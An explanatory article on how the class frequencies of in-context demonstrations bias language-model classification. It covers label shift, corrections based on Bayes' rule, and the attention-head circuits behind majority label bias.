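# How the class frequencies of in-context examples bias language model predictions

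## In-context examples, class frequencies and label shift

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. It is commonly used for text classification. Suppose a developer wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The developer writes a prompt containing eight labelled reviews, seven positive and one negative, followed by an unlabelled review for the model to label. The developer then uses the same eight examples to classify several thousand new reviews, half of which are negative. Language models tend to label too many of these reviews positive.

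*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described this tendency in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, and called it majority label bias. Its strength varies with the balance of examples and with the model. In eight-example prompts for 197 two-class tasks, *Beyond Performance* (2024) found a notable rise in bias only when the classes were split seven to one or eight to zero. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that the labels on past cases in the prompt pulled decisions towards the same label in four of seven newer models, with no such effect detected in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra.

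### How a model turns examples into a label

Each labelled review in the prompt is a demonstration and the unlabelled one at the end is the query, to use the terms in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A sample prompt from Zhao and colleagues has two demonstrations, "Subpar acting", labelled Negative, and "Beautiful film", labelled Positive. The query "Amazing" follows, and the prompt ends at "Sentiment:" without a label.

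A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At the end of that prompt some of the probability falls on "Positive", some on "Negative", and the rest on thousands of irrelevant tokens. To classify, the developer keeps only the two label words and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If "Positive" has 0.42 and "Negative" 0.18, the rescaled values are 0.70 and 0.30, and the prediction is positive. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the rule as

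predicted label = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x)

where C is the set of possible labels, x₁ to x_k are the demonstration inputs, y₁ to y_k their labels, and x is the query. The labels of all k demonstrations stand in the condition. Nothing in the rule marks their proportions as an accident of how the developer put the prompt together.

The model also can't simply ignore those labels, since they may be its only source of information about the task. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave base models of three to four billion parameters a dozen sentences with invented labels, "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The models labelled a new sentence correctly in a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network), although pretraining could not have taught them what the labels meant.

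The same method of choosing an answer works when a model grades other models. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They took whichever of the tokens "Yes" and "No" had the higher score as the verdict, so any bias towards one token directly changes the share of answers the judge accepts.

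### Four sets of class shares

A label prior is the share of each class in a dataset. The review example involves four label priors, one of which has not been given yet. Suppose the developer took the eight demonstrations from a larger labelled collection, the annotated pool, in which 80% of reviews are positive.

| Set | Positive share | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated pool | 80% | Count the labels in the collection |
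| Prompt | 87.5% (seven of eight) | Count the demonstrations |
| Test distribution | 50% | Label a random sample of the new reviews |
| In-context label prior | Unknown until measured | Average the model's predicted probabilities over many inputs |

Class frequencies in the prompt can differ from those in the pool by chance. If the developer draws eight reviews at random from a pool that is 80% positive, about half of all draws will contain seven or eight positives. Even with a balanced pool, about 7% of draws will contain at least seven reviews from the same class. Many systems instead choose the examples most similar to each query. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) warns that with an unbalanced dataset, all the examples chosen this way may come from one class, and the model may repeat that class whatever the query contains.

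The in-context label prior is the least familiar of the four. It is the set of class shares that the prompted model behaves as if it expected, and no one can read it off the prompt. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) estimates it by having the model write 100 new inputs in the style of the demonstrations, classifying each with the same prompt, and averaging the results:

p̂(y) = (1/L) Σ P(y | demonstrations, x_l), with L = 100 inputs x₁ to x_L

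In one illustration with positive demonstrations, the model wrote reviews such as "pretty darn good", and the average probability of the positive label was 0.96.

This prior can differ from the class frequencies in the prompt. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an estimated positive share above one half for every tested mix of four demonstrations except four negatives. Some of this bias exists before the model processes any demonstrations. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) separates this built-in preference for label words that were frequent in the pretraining text from bias that comes from the demonstrations, including their order.

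An estimate of the in-context prior also depends on which inputs the predictions are averaged over. Reviews that the model writes itself resemble the demonstrations, so part of the 0.96 reflects reviews that really were favourable. On the developer's actual test reviews, half of which are favourable, a flawless and fully confident classifier would average 50% under any prompt. Estimates from the two procedures are therefore not interchangeable.

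### Which gap researchers mean by "shift"

Here, "label-prior shift" means only the difference between the class shares of the demonstrations and those of the test distribution. Zhao and colleagues created such a shift when they gave GPT-3 unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews as demonstrations and scored it on a balanced set. Ahmad and colleagues also varied the demonstrations, changing the balance of Yes and No in the judge's examples while keeping the answers being judged fixed. Both groups use the terms "bias" or "skew" more often than "shift".

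In *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the mismatch between the class frequencies of the test set and those of the annotated pool from which in-context examples are selected. Only the few selected examples enter the prompt, so their results depend on the selection method as well as on the pool. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* uses "label shift" to mean a difference between the in-context label prior and the true class shares of the data.

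Closing one of these gaps can leave another open. If the developer picks four positive and four negative reviews from the 80% pool, the class frequencies in the prompt match those in the test distribution, but the pool is still imbalanced. A model with a strong built-in preference may also still predict as if 70% of reviews were positive.

Some related papers use "shift" to mean something other than label shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses it for the difference between the prompts in a model's instruction training and the prompts users type after its release. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) counts wrong labels in the demonstrations as a distribution shift because they contradict patterns in the training data.

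### Label shift, changed inputs and wrong labels

Statisticians had a precise notion of label shift well before anyone prompted a language model. Write x for an input, y for its class, p for the distribution that a classifier learned from and q for the one it now faces. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define label shift by two conditions:

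q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y)

Under label shift, the proportion of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In the film review example, favourable reviews in the test data read like those in the prompt, and only their proportion differs. Moreo (2025) gives "prior probability shift" as a synonym in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, and medical researchers usually say "prevalence shift".

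Lipton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a pneumonia detector. Its developers train it in August on chest X-rays from the previous year, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. The disease causes the signs on the X-ray, so we can reasonably assume that an infected lung looks the same in both months. But the probability of disease given a symptom changes, so a cough during an epidemic is better evidence of pneumonia than the same cough in summer.

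In covariate shift, the input texts change but the correct label for any given text stays the same, as when demonstrations in one dialect precede queries in another. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* found that changes of domain and dialect caused significant drops in accuracy. Label noise consists of wrong labels on individual examples, such as a glowing review marked Negative, and can occur at any class balance. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) therefore tests corrupted labels and imbalanced labels separately.

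Real data satisfy the definition of label shift only roughly. Gao and colleagues compared the topics of pool and test texts class by class, in a news dataset and a set of product reviews, and found some divergence in every class. Two finite samples would rarely match exactly, so this result alone does not show that the difference does harm. The problem is more acute in a short prompt, because a class with few examples is poorly represented as well as rare. The single negative review in the seven-to-one prompt has to represent all negative reviews, and if it complains only about the sound, the prompt contains no complaint about the acting.

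### Where mismatches come from

Rare classes are hard to collect. If one message in a hundred contains a threat, someone who labels 200 random messages will find about two. Annotation is expensive, as *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) points out. Random selection from imbalanced data can also fill most of the prompt with examples from the common classes. Pools of examples often have a few large classes and many small ones. In an emotion dataset that Gao and colleagues cite, joy makes up 33% of the examples and surprise 4%.

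Other mismatches are deliberate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the true label shares of two labelled sets can differ because people who test an automated judge often build one to study its errors and the other to reflect realistic use. Lipton and colleagues observe that developers of image classifiers commonly train on equal numbers of images per class, although real classes are rarely equal in size. A balanced prompt creates the same mismatch when the data are skewed, as when a prompt contains four threats and four harmless messages but only one in a hundred incoming messages is a threat.

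Class frequencies also change after deployment. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, mention changing patterns of fraud, trending topics on social media, and diseases whose frequency differs between hospitals. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that helps doctors find early cancers of the oesophagus, adds that class frequencies can vary with the season and with how a study selects its patients. A prompt stays the same through these changes unless someone edits it. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that the error rates of confidence thresholds set on evaluation data can also change when the class frequencies in deployment differ from those in that data.

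### Random labels do not test class shares

In a well-known study, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels of 16 demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two scoring methods, on 26 datasets. Performance mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with average losses of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. This seems to suggest that the labels in a prompt hardly matter, but some losses were larger. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

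The experiment tested whether it matters that each input is paired with its correct label. It also changed the class frequencies, though this was not its aim, because it drew the random labels with equal probability from the set of possible labels. Applied to the seven-to-one prompt, this procedure would produce on average four positive and four negative labels, half of them wrong. The class frequencies would then match those of the test data on average, which could partly offset the harm from the wrong labels and leave only a small loss in performance.

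In an appendix, Min and colleagues drew the random labels in the proportions of the training data instead of equally. The drop in performance from using random labels shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL, a 774-million-parameter model trained specifically for in-context learning, and from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J. This improvement could come from the more faithful class shares or from more labels being correct by chance, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. In a dataset with an 80–20 split, labels drawn in proportion match the truth 68% of the time, against 50% for labels drawn equally.

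Later papers sometimes read more into the result. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that the label distribution of the demonstrations affects the output more than the correctness of the labels does. Min and colleagues did show that the choice of label words matters. When they replaced the real labels with random English words, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. But how often each label appears is a separate variable, and testing it requires prompts in which every label is correct and only the number of demonstrations per class changes.

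## How a wrong label prior changes the decision

Suppose every label in a prompt is correct and only the class frequencies differ from those in the test data. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of this mismatch on a classifier that follows the rules of probability. Language models follow those rules only roughly, but we can still use the calculation to work out what kind of error to expect and which measurements would reveal it.

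### From the prior to the decision threshold

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a review x is positive is

P(positive | x) = p(x | positive) × P(positive) / p(x)

and the formula for the negative class has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels p(x) and leaves

P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) = [p(x | positive) / p(x | negative)] × [P(positive) / P(negative)]

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds that the review is positive once we have read it. The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a text occurs among positive reviews and among negative ones. The second bracket is the prior odds, which depend only on the class shares. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

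log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The model answers "positive" when this sum is above zero. If the classes are equally common, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the answer depends only on the text. If the model instead behaves as though 80% of reviews were positive, the prior odds are 4, which adds log 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds of every review. The model then answers "positive" unless the text is at least four times as likely under the negative class as under the positive class.

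Suppose a review's text is three times as likely under "negative" as under "positive", so its likelihood ratio is 1/3. If the true prior is 50/50, the posterior odds of "positive" are 1/3, a probability of 25%. If the in-context examples set the prior to 80% positive and 20% negative, the odds are 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, a probability of 57%. The model then labels the review positive, although three in four reviews with this likelihood ratio are negative.

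The added constant is the same for every review, but it changes few labels. A review that is 100 times more likely under "negative" goes from 1% to about 4% positive and keeps its label. Only reviews with a likelihood ratio between 1/4 and 1 switch, all from negative to positive.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) derived this result in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* for ordinary classifiers whose training data have different class shares from the data they are later used on. Their correction multiplies each class probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the film review, 0.571 × 0.5/0.8 is 0.357 and 0.429 × 0.5/0.2 is 1.071, and rescaling the first gives back the correct 25%.

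The derivation holds only if the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement when the class label is the only basis for choosing training examples. A developer who picks seven random positive reviews and one random negative review satisfies it, but a system that retrieves the examples most similar to the query does not, because it chooses them by content.

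A correction for changed class frequencies can easily move the decision threshold in the wrong direction. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026), Jhawar and Wang consider a classifier whose scores form two bell curves, with a threshold halfway between them. When positive cases become more common, the average score rises. A method that moves the threshold to the new average raises it, but Bayes' rule requires a lower threshold because a borderline case is now more likely to be positive. They prove that recentring in this situation always produces more errors than leaving the threshold alone. Recentring would have been right if every score had risen by the same amount while the class shares stayed equal. Both changes raise the average score, so the average alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

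### The cost in recall and accuracy

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a classifier gives each review a score. The scores of positive reviews are normally distributed around 1 and those of negative reviews around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood ratio of a score s is then 2s, so the best threshold for balanced data is zero. Adding 1.39 to every review's log-odds moves the threshold to −0.69.

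| Measure, on balanced test data | Prior of 50/50 | Prior of 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive recall (share of positive reviews labelled positive) | 84% | 95% |
| Negative recall (share of negative reviews labelled negative) | 84% | 62% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two recalls) | 84% | 79% |
| Share of all reviews labelled positive | 50% | 67% |
| AUROC | 92% | 92% |

Among 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, the wrong prior causes the model to label 113 more positive reviews correctly but 221 fewer negative ones. The loss is larger than the gain because every review that changes label has a score below zero, where negative reviews outnumber positive ones. AUROC, the probability that a random positive review scores above a random negative one, stays the same because the wrong prior adds the same constant to every score, which does not change their order.

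How much the wrong prior hurts accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. When the means are one standard deviation apart, the same prior lowers balanced accuracy from 69% to 58% and negative recall to 19%. When they are four standard deviations apart, balanced accuracy falls only from 98% to 97%. A strong bias can be hard to detect from accuracy on an easy dataset because few reviews are near the threshold.

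A balanced prior can also be wrong. *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) simulates two normally distributed classes whose shares change from equal to 80/20 while the classifier still assumes equal shares. It misclassified 1,269 of 8,000 cases in the larger class and 319 of 2,000 in the smaller, an error rate of 15.9%. This is the error rate for two equally wide normal curves with means two standard deviations apart. For such curves, a threshold based on the new shares would lower the error rate to about 11%, but it would misclassify more of the smaller class. Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally regardless of their shares, so the old threshold is already the best by that measure.

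### Why a few one-sided examples can shift the prior

One explanation for why a model would take its prior from eight reviews is that in-context learning amounts to inferring which task the prompt belongs to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the text well, a model has to infer this hidden pattern, which they call a latent concept. In a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the concept links names to nationalities, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

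In this account, the prediction is an average over all the concepts the model learned in pretraining:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each concept's weight, p(concept | prompt), is proportional to how common the concept was in pretraining multiplied by how well it predicts the examples. Xie and colleagues proved that as the number of examples grows, the weight concentrates on the right concept and the model's answer approaches the best possible one. The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining distribution perfectly, that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that generate text), and that the right concept is distinct enough from the others. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and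 the hidden concepts in the training text were crucial for in-context learning.

Majority label bias occurs when the prompt has few examples, and the proof gives no guarantee in that case. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* applies the account to film reviews. Besides the intended task, which produces both positive and negative reviews, the model may have learned a task that produces only positive ones, because pretraining text contains runs of positive reviews. If all the examples in the prompt are positive, they fit this second task better than the intended one.

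A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. The intended task, in which half the reviews are positive, starts with a probability of 95%, and the positive-only task starts with 5%. Each positive demonstration is twice as likely under the positive-only task, so four in a row multiply that task's odds by 16 and raise its probability to 46%. The expected share of positive reviews, averaged over the two tasks, is then 73%. This average is the in-context label prior, and it affects the decision as prior odds do in Bayes' rule.

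A single negative demonstration rules out the positive-only task, but tasks that yield mostly positive reviews remain plausible. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, the expected share after h positive reviews among n is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

For the seven-to-one prompt, this is 8/10, the 80% used in the worked example. A rational reader with no other information would also expect 80% of the reviews to be positive if the eight demonstrations were a random sample of the reviews to be classified. The mistake is treating them as a random sample when they are not.

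Coin flips test this kind of inference directly because there is no text to interpret, only frequencies. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models sequences of heads and tails and compared their predictions for the next flip with the Bayesian answer. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in words did little for models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Examples worked better, and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, three flips brought a clear improvement, although even 100 did not remove the error completely.

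Gupta and colleagues also used sequences in which the share of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. A Bayesian rule that discounts older flips matched the models' predictions better than one that counts all flips equally. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1, the best fit multiplied the weight of earlier flips by 0.47 at each step, so a flip three places back had about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. For the base model, the factor was 0.88. If models discount earlier labels in a classification prompt in the same way, the position of the one negative review matters as well as its presence.

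The size of the update also varies between models. In the coin-flip test of *BayesBench* (2026), models usually shifted their estimates in the direction of the evidence, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became too confident. The formula above therefore gives a reference point for the in-context prior but does not predict its value in a given model.

A test with real sentences supports the broader idea that examples add up as evidence for a hidden concept. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions with answers that matched a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one. They modelled its behaviour as log prior odds plus a log-likelihood ratio that grows with the number of examples. On held-out data, the predictions correlated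 at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. They let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, whereas under Bayes' rule it would grow in proportion if the examples were independent. "Yes" and "No" each matched the personality in half of the questions, so the experiment examines how a model identifies a task but doesn't test the effect of class frequencies.

Other results fit a purely Bayesian account less well. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reports that models give more weight to examples near the query and do not fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

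### Does the model get only the prior wrong?

If a skewed prompt changes only the prior, the model should still rank reviews correctly but put the threshold in the wrong place. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* tests this prediction on SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers gave GPT2-XL four demonstrations in different mixes and orders, with three random runs for each arrangement. They measured ranking by AUROC and the final labels by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes.

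Average AUROC was typically above 0.95 and changed little from prompt to prompt, while average F1 hardly reached 0.8 and varied widely. The estimated label prior followed the majority label in the demonstrations, so its positive share was higher when more of them were positive. GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) showed similar trends. The researchers concluded that the model's main error is label shift and that the within-class distributions are largely intact.

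This explanation predicts both the stable ranking and the moving prior. The gap between an AUROC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two metrics are on different scales. If the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.88 on balanced data, even with the best threshold. Under that assumption, a wrong threshold would account for about 8 points of the gap, and the rest would exist under any prior.

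AUROC also cannot show that the model has the right distribution of texts within each class, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier in the illustration has an in-context prior of 80/20 but also uses only a third of each log-likelihood ratio, its AUROC is still 92%, but negative recall falls to 14% and balanced accuracy to 57%. A second classifier that uses the full ratios and has a prior of 64 to 1 would give each review the same label as the first. The two classifiers therefore have the same AUROC and F1, although the prior is the sole error only in the second.

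The researchers partly concede this in their discussion of limitations, saying that a high AUROC is necessary but not sufficient for good within-class distributions. But it isn't necessary when classes overlap. The classifier in the illustration has exactly the right distributions and reaches only 92%, because some negative reviews look more positive than some positive ones. The test is adequate for the researchers' repair, generative calibration, which they say needs only a good ranking because it works by moving the threshold.

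Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, separate the two possible errors. With one class as the reference, they write the true log-odds of any other class as

true log-odds = model's log-odds + within-class correction + prior correction

The prior correction is the same for every input. The within-class correction depends on the text and is zero only if the model has the right distribution of texts in each class. Under pure label shift, the within-class correction can be left out.

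Correcting the prior barely helped in one experiment, which gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct eight demonstrations from SST-5, a dataset of film reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The model's accuracy was 24%, and guessing would give about 20%. Methods that correct only the prior reached 25%, while a method that could also rescale the model's log-odds reached 44%. To separate "negative" from "very negative", that method multiplied the log-odds by −0.19. The negative multiplier means that the model ranked reviews in the wrong order on this pair, which correcting the prior cannot fix because it only moves the threshold between the labels.

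The two results are compatible because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. GPT2-XL had to separate praise from complaint, while Qwen2 had to separate neighbouring grades of complaint and was barely better than chance. Label shift describes the SST-2 result well, but whether it holds for another task depends on how well the model ranks that task's inputs.

### How much each demonstration moves the prior

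The account so far treats the demonstrations as a batch, but a language model reads them in order. At the end of each demonstration's text, just before the label, the model already assigns a probability to every possible label. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* uses this probability to describe how the prior changes from one demonstration to the next. It defines the surprise of the j-th demonstration, with text e_j and label y_j, as

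surprise = −log P(y_j | e_j, the demonstrations before it)

A label with a predicted probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30.

Let z stand for a possible task. Updating the weights of the tasks by Bayes' rule changes the prior of any label y′ as follows:

new prior of y′ = old prior of y′ + Cov(P(y′ | z), P(e_j, y_j | z)) / E[P(e_j, y_j | z)]

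The expectation E and the covariance are taken over the tasks that are still plausible. The sign of the covariance determines whether the prior of y′ rises or falls. It rises if tasks that often yield y′ are also good at predicting the new demonstration. The denominator is the probability of the demonstration averaged over tasks, so the same covariance changes the prior more when the demonstration was unexpected.

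In a simplified example that ignores the texts, two tasks are equally plausible, one with 50% positive reviews and one with 90%. The expected positive share is 70%. A positive demonstration raises it to about 76%, a change of 6 points, while a negative demonstration lowers it to about 57%, a change of 13 points. The rarer label moves the prior more because it was less probable beforehand.

The researchers derive the link between surprise and the size of the change only loosely. A label can be surprising without the whole demonstration being improbable, because the demonstration's probability also depends on how unusual its text is. They therefore tested the link on Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, using four two-class datasets for tasks that included recognising paraphrases and detecting machine-written abstracts. They added one demonstration to a fixed set and estimated the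 prior of the positive class before and after, then repeated this with many different additions.

The surprise of each added example was given a plus sign if the example was positive and a minus sign if it was negative, then rank-correlated with the positive-class prior. The correlations were positive and statistically significant on all four datasets, and strongest among added examples with the same label. More surprising positive examples were associated with a higher positive prior, and more surprising negative examples with a lower one.

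The correlations across both labels together were sometimes unstable. The researchers attribute this to an anti-recency bias, a tendency to predict labels other than the one the model has just seen. This bias opposed the expected effect of the added label, and on the paraphrase dataset it faded as the number of demonstrations grew from 3 to 20. In the coin-flip experiments, models instead gave extra weight to recent evidence, so the effect of order may differ between models and tasks.

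In the experiments, how far an added example moved the prior depended on how unexpected the example was. If tasks differed only in their class shares, the text of an example would cancel out of the update formula, and every positive example added to a given prompt would move the prior by the same amount. Within the Bayesian account, the variation means that an example also changes the model's estimate of which texts go with which label. Two prompts with seven positive reviews and one negative could therefore produce different priors, depending on which reviews they contain. A complaint labelled negative is expected, so it should move the prior less than a lukewarm review with the same label.

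The experiment does not prove that surprise causes the shift, because surprising examples may also differ in length, clarity or topic. Knowing the size of the surprise, and not just its sign, also has modest practical value. The researchers trained their correction method, surprise calibration, once with the full surprise values and once with only their signs. For Qwen2.5-3B with three demonstrations, using the full values instead of the signs raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on SST-2, the paraphrase dataset and a question-answering dataset. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

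## What happens inside the model

Bayes' rule predicts how a wrong prior over labels changes a model's answers, but it does not explain how the model forms that prior from the labels in its prompt. Researchers have looked for the explanation mainly in attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another.

### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the prompt and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. At a given token, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. The weights add up to one, and raising a token's score by one multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7. The head collects information from the tokens in proportion to their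 weights and adds it to the given token's vector. Layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately.

The model computes its prediction from the final token's vector after the last layer. In the film review prompt, that token is the colon after "Sentiment". The eight labels can affect the answer only through attention heads, which carry information from the labels to that colon.

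Attention weights show where a head collects information, but not whether that information affects the answer. Researchers test this with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a single label, and copy an internal value from one run into the other. If copying one head's output moves the answer halfway to that of the other prompt, the head accounts for about half of the effect. A related method, ablation, removes a head's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average value.

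### Heads that copy labels indiscriminately

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato et al., 2024) divides in-context classification into three steps. The model first condenses each demonstration's text into the token just before its label, such as a colon, and then merges this summary into the label token. At the end of the prompt, some attention heads attend to the label tokens whose summaries resemble the query and copy their labels to the final token.

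Cho and colleagues studied how attention heads copy label information from the demonstrations in a prompt. They tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion) on six datasets, mostly with four demonstrations. In Llama 3 70B, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to label tokens failed a test of whether they attended strongly to the correct ones. Averaged over all heads, attention hardly favoured the correct labels. They conclude that most heads copy label information almost at random, which biases the prediction towards labels that are frequent in the prompt.

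In the prompt with seven positive examples and one negative, an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels gets seven eighths of its label information from positive labels, whatever the query contains. It therefore adds roughly the same amount to the positive score of every review, much as a wrong prior does in Bayes' rule. Heads that attend more selectively supply the part of the score that depends on the review's text.

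This explanation is plausible, but Cho and colleagues inferred the frequency bias from average attention and did not vary the number of demonstrations per label. Their ablations suggest that labels also affect the answer indirectly, for example through earlier colons that had already collected label information. When they cut all attention from label tokens to the final token in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%, which was still above the 51% the model reached with no demonstrations.

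### A circuit for looking up labels

Gao and Gao traced the lookup in more detail, using pairs of prompts that differed only in one sentence, one label or the query. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the figures here are for Qwen3-4B. Their main prompts had the same number of demonstrations for each label, usually six.

The lookup starts at the label tokens. Each one stores its own identity, "foo" or "bar", and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class there. Patching showed that later heads use the two differently. When Gao and Gao exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, 86% of the change in the answer passed through the label tokens' values, the information a head copies from a token. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the log-odds of the correct label fell by 2.87, of which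 2.35 passed through the keys, which determine how much attention a token receives. Substituting another sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the query with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. Removing twenty of them lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed them by 0.02. No head directly contributed more than 0.2, so the answer is the sum of many small contributions.

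The readers work properly only if some label in the prompt appears at least twice, which heads in the early layers detect. Without a repeated label, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy little from the labels. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The readers can still look up a label that appears only once if other labels repeat. This suggests that the repeated positive labels in the seven-to-one prompt would let the readers find the single negative one.

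The readers also favour labels near the end of the prompt. *UniBias* (2024) reports a similar preference in Llama-2 7B, where certain heads attended most to the last example even when the examples were in reverse order. In Qwen3-4B, about two dozen "brake" heads counteract this preference by lowering the score of the most recent label. Removing them raised the log-odds of the correct label by 1.39 on average, but the model then tended to predict whichever label came last.

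Gao and Gao describe the final feed-forward blocks as a prior towards the label seen most often, which sounds more like majority label bias than any other part of the circuit does. But the twelve-demonstration prompts had equal numbers of each label. The blocks lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.11 in those prompts, which is little evidence of what they would do in a prompt with seven positive labels and one negative.

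### What unequal counts would do to attention

Because the readers use softmax, Gao and Gao could write the share of attention that each one gives to matching labels as a formula:

share on matching labels = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

Here n is the number of label tokens whose stored class matches the query, N is the total number of label tokens, and L is the extra score the head gives a match. The constant c covers the rest of the prompt, including the first token. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B.

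They did not test prompts in which one label outnumbers another, so what the formula implies for such prompts is an inference. Dividing the attention on positive labels by the attention on negative labels cancels c, and taking logarithms gives

log (attention to positive / attention to negative) = log (number of positive / number of negative) ± L

with a plus sign for a positive query and a minus sign for a negative one. The label counts enter as a separate term that is the same for every query, just as the prior odds do in Bayes' rule.

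In the seven-to-one prompt this term is log 7, or 1.95. A head would give the single negative label more attention than the seven positive ones only if the query is negative and L is above 1.95. Gao and Gao put a single reader's preference for matching labels at 0.2 to 0.4, although a few readers are much more selective. With L = 0.3, the positive labels would receive about five times as much attention as the negative one on a negative query and about nine times as much on a positive query. The model's odds for the two labels also depend on what each head copies and on the brakes and feed-forward blocks, so they can't be read from these ratios alone.

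The formula probably overstates the effect of large counts. When Gao and Gao applied it to prompts with eighteen demonstrations, it predicted too much attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads. Each head's total attention to matching labels seemed to stay nearly the same regardless of how many there were. In one head, the total was 18% with six matching labels and 19% with nine. If the same holds when the counts are unequal, additional positive labels would mostly take attention from other positive labels, and the bias would level off.

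Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, measured attention with unequal class counts, though only in very short prompts. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J two "foo" and two "bar" demonstrations and studied twelve heads in each model that strongly affected the answer. When they deleted one "foo" demonstration, attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. Attention weights must add up to one, so some change of this kind is unavoidable. The deleted demonstration was also nearest the query, so its position may have contributed.

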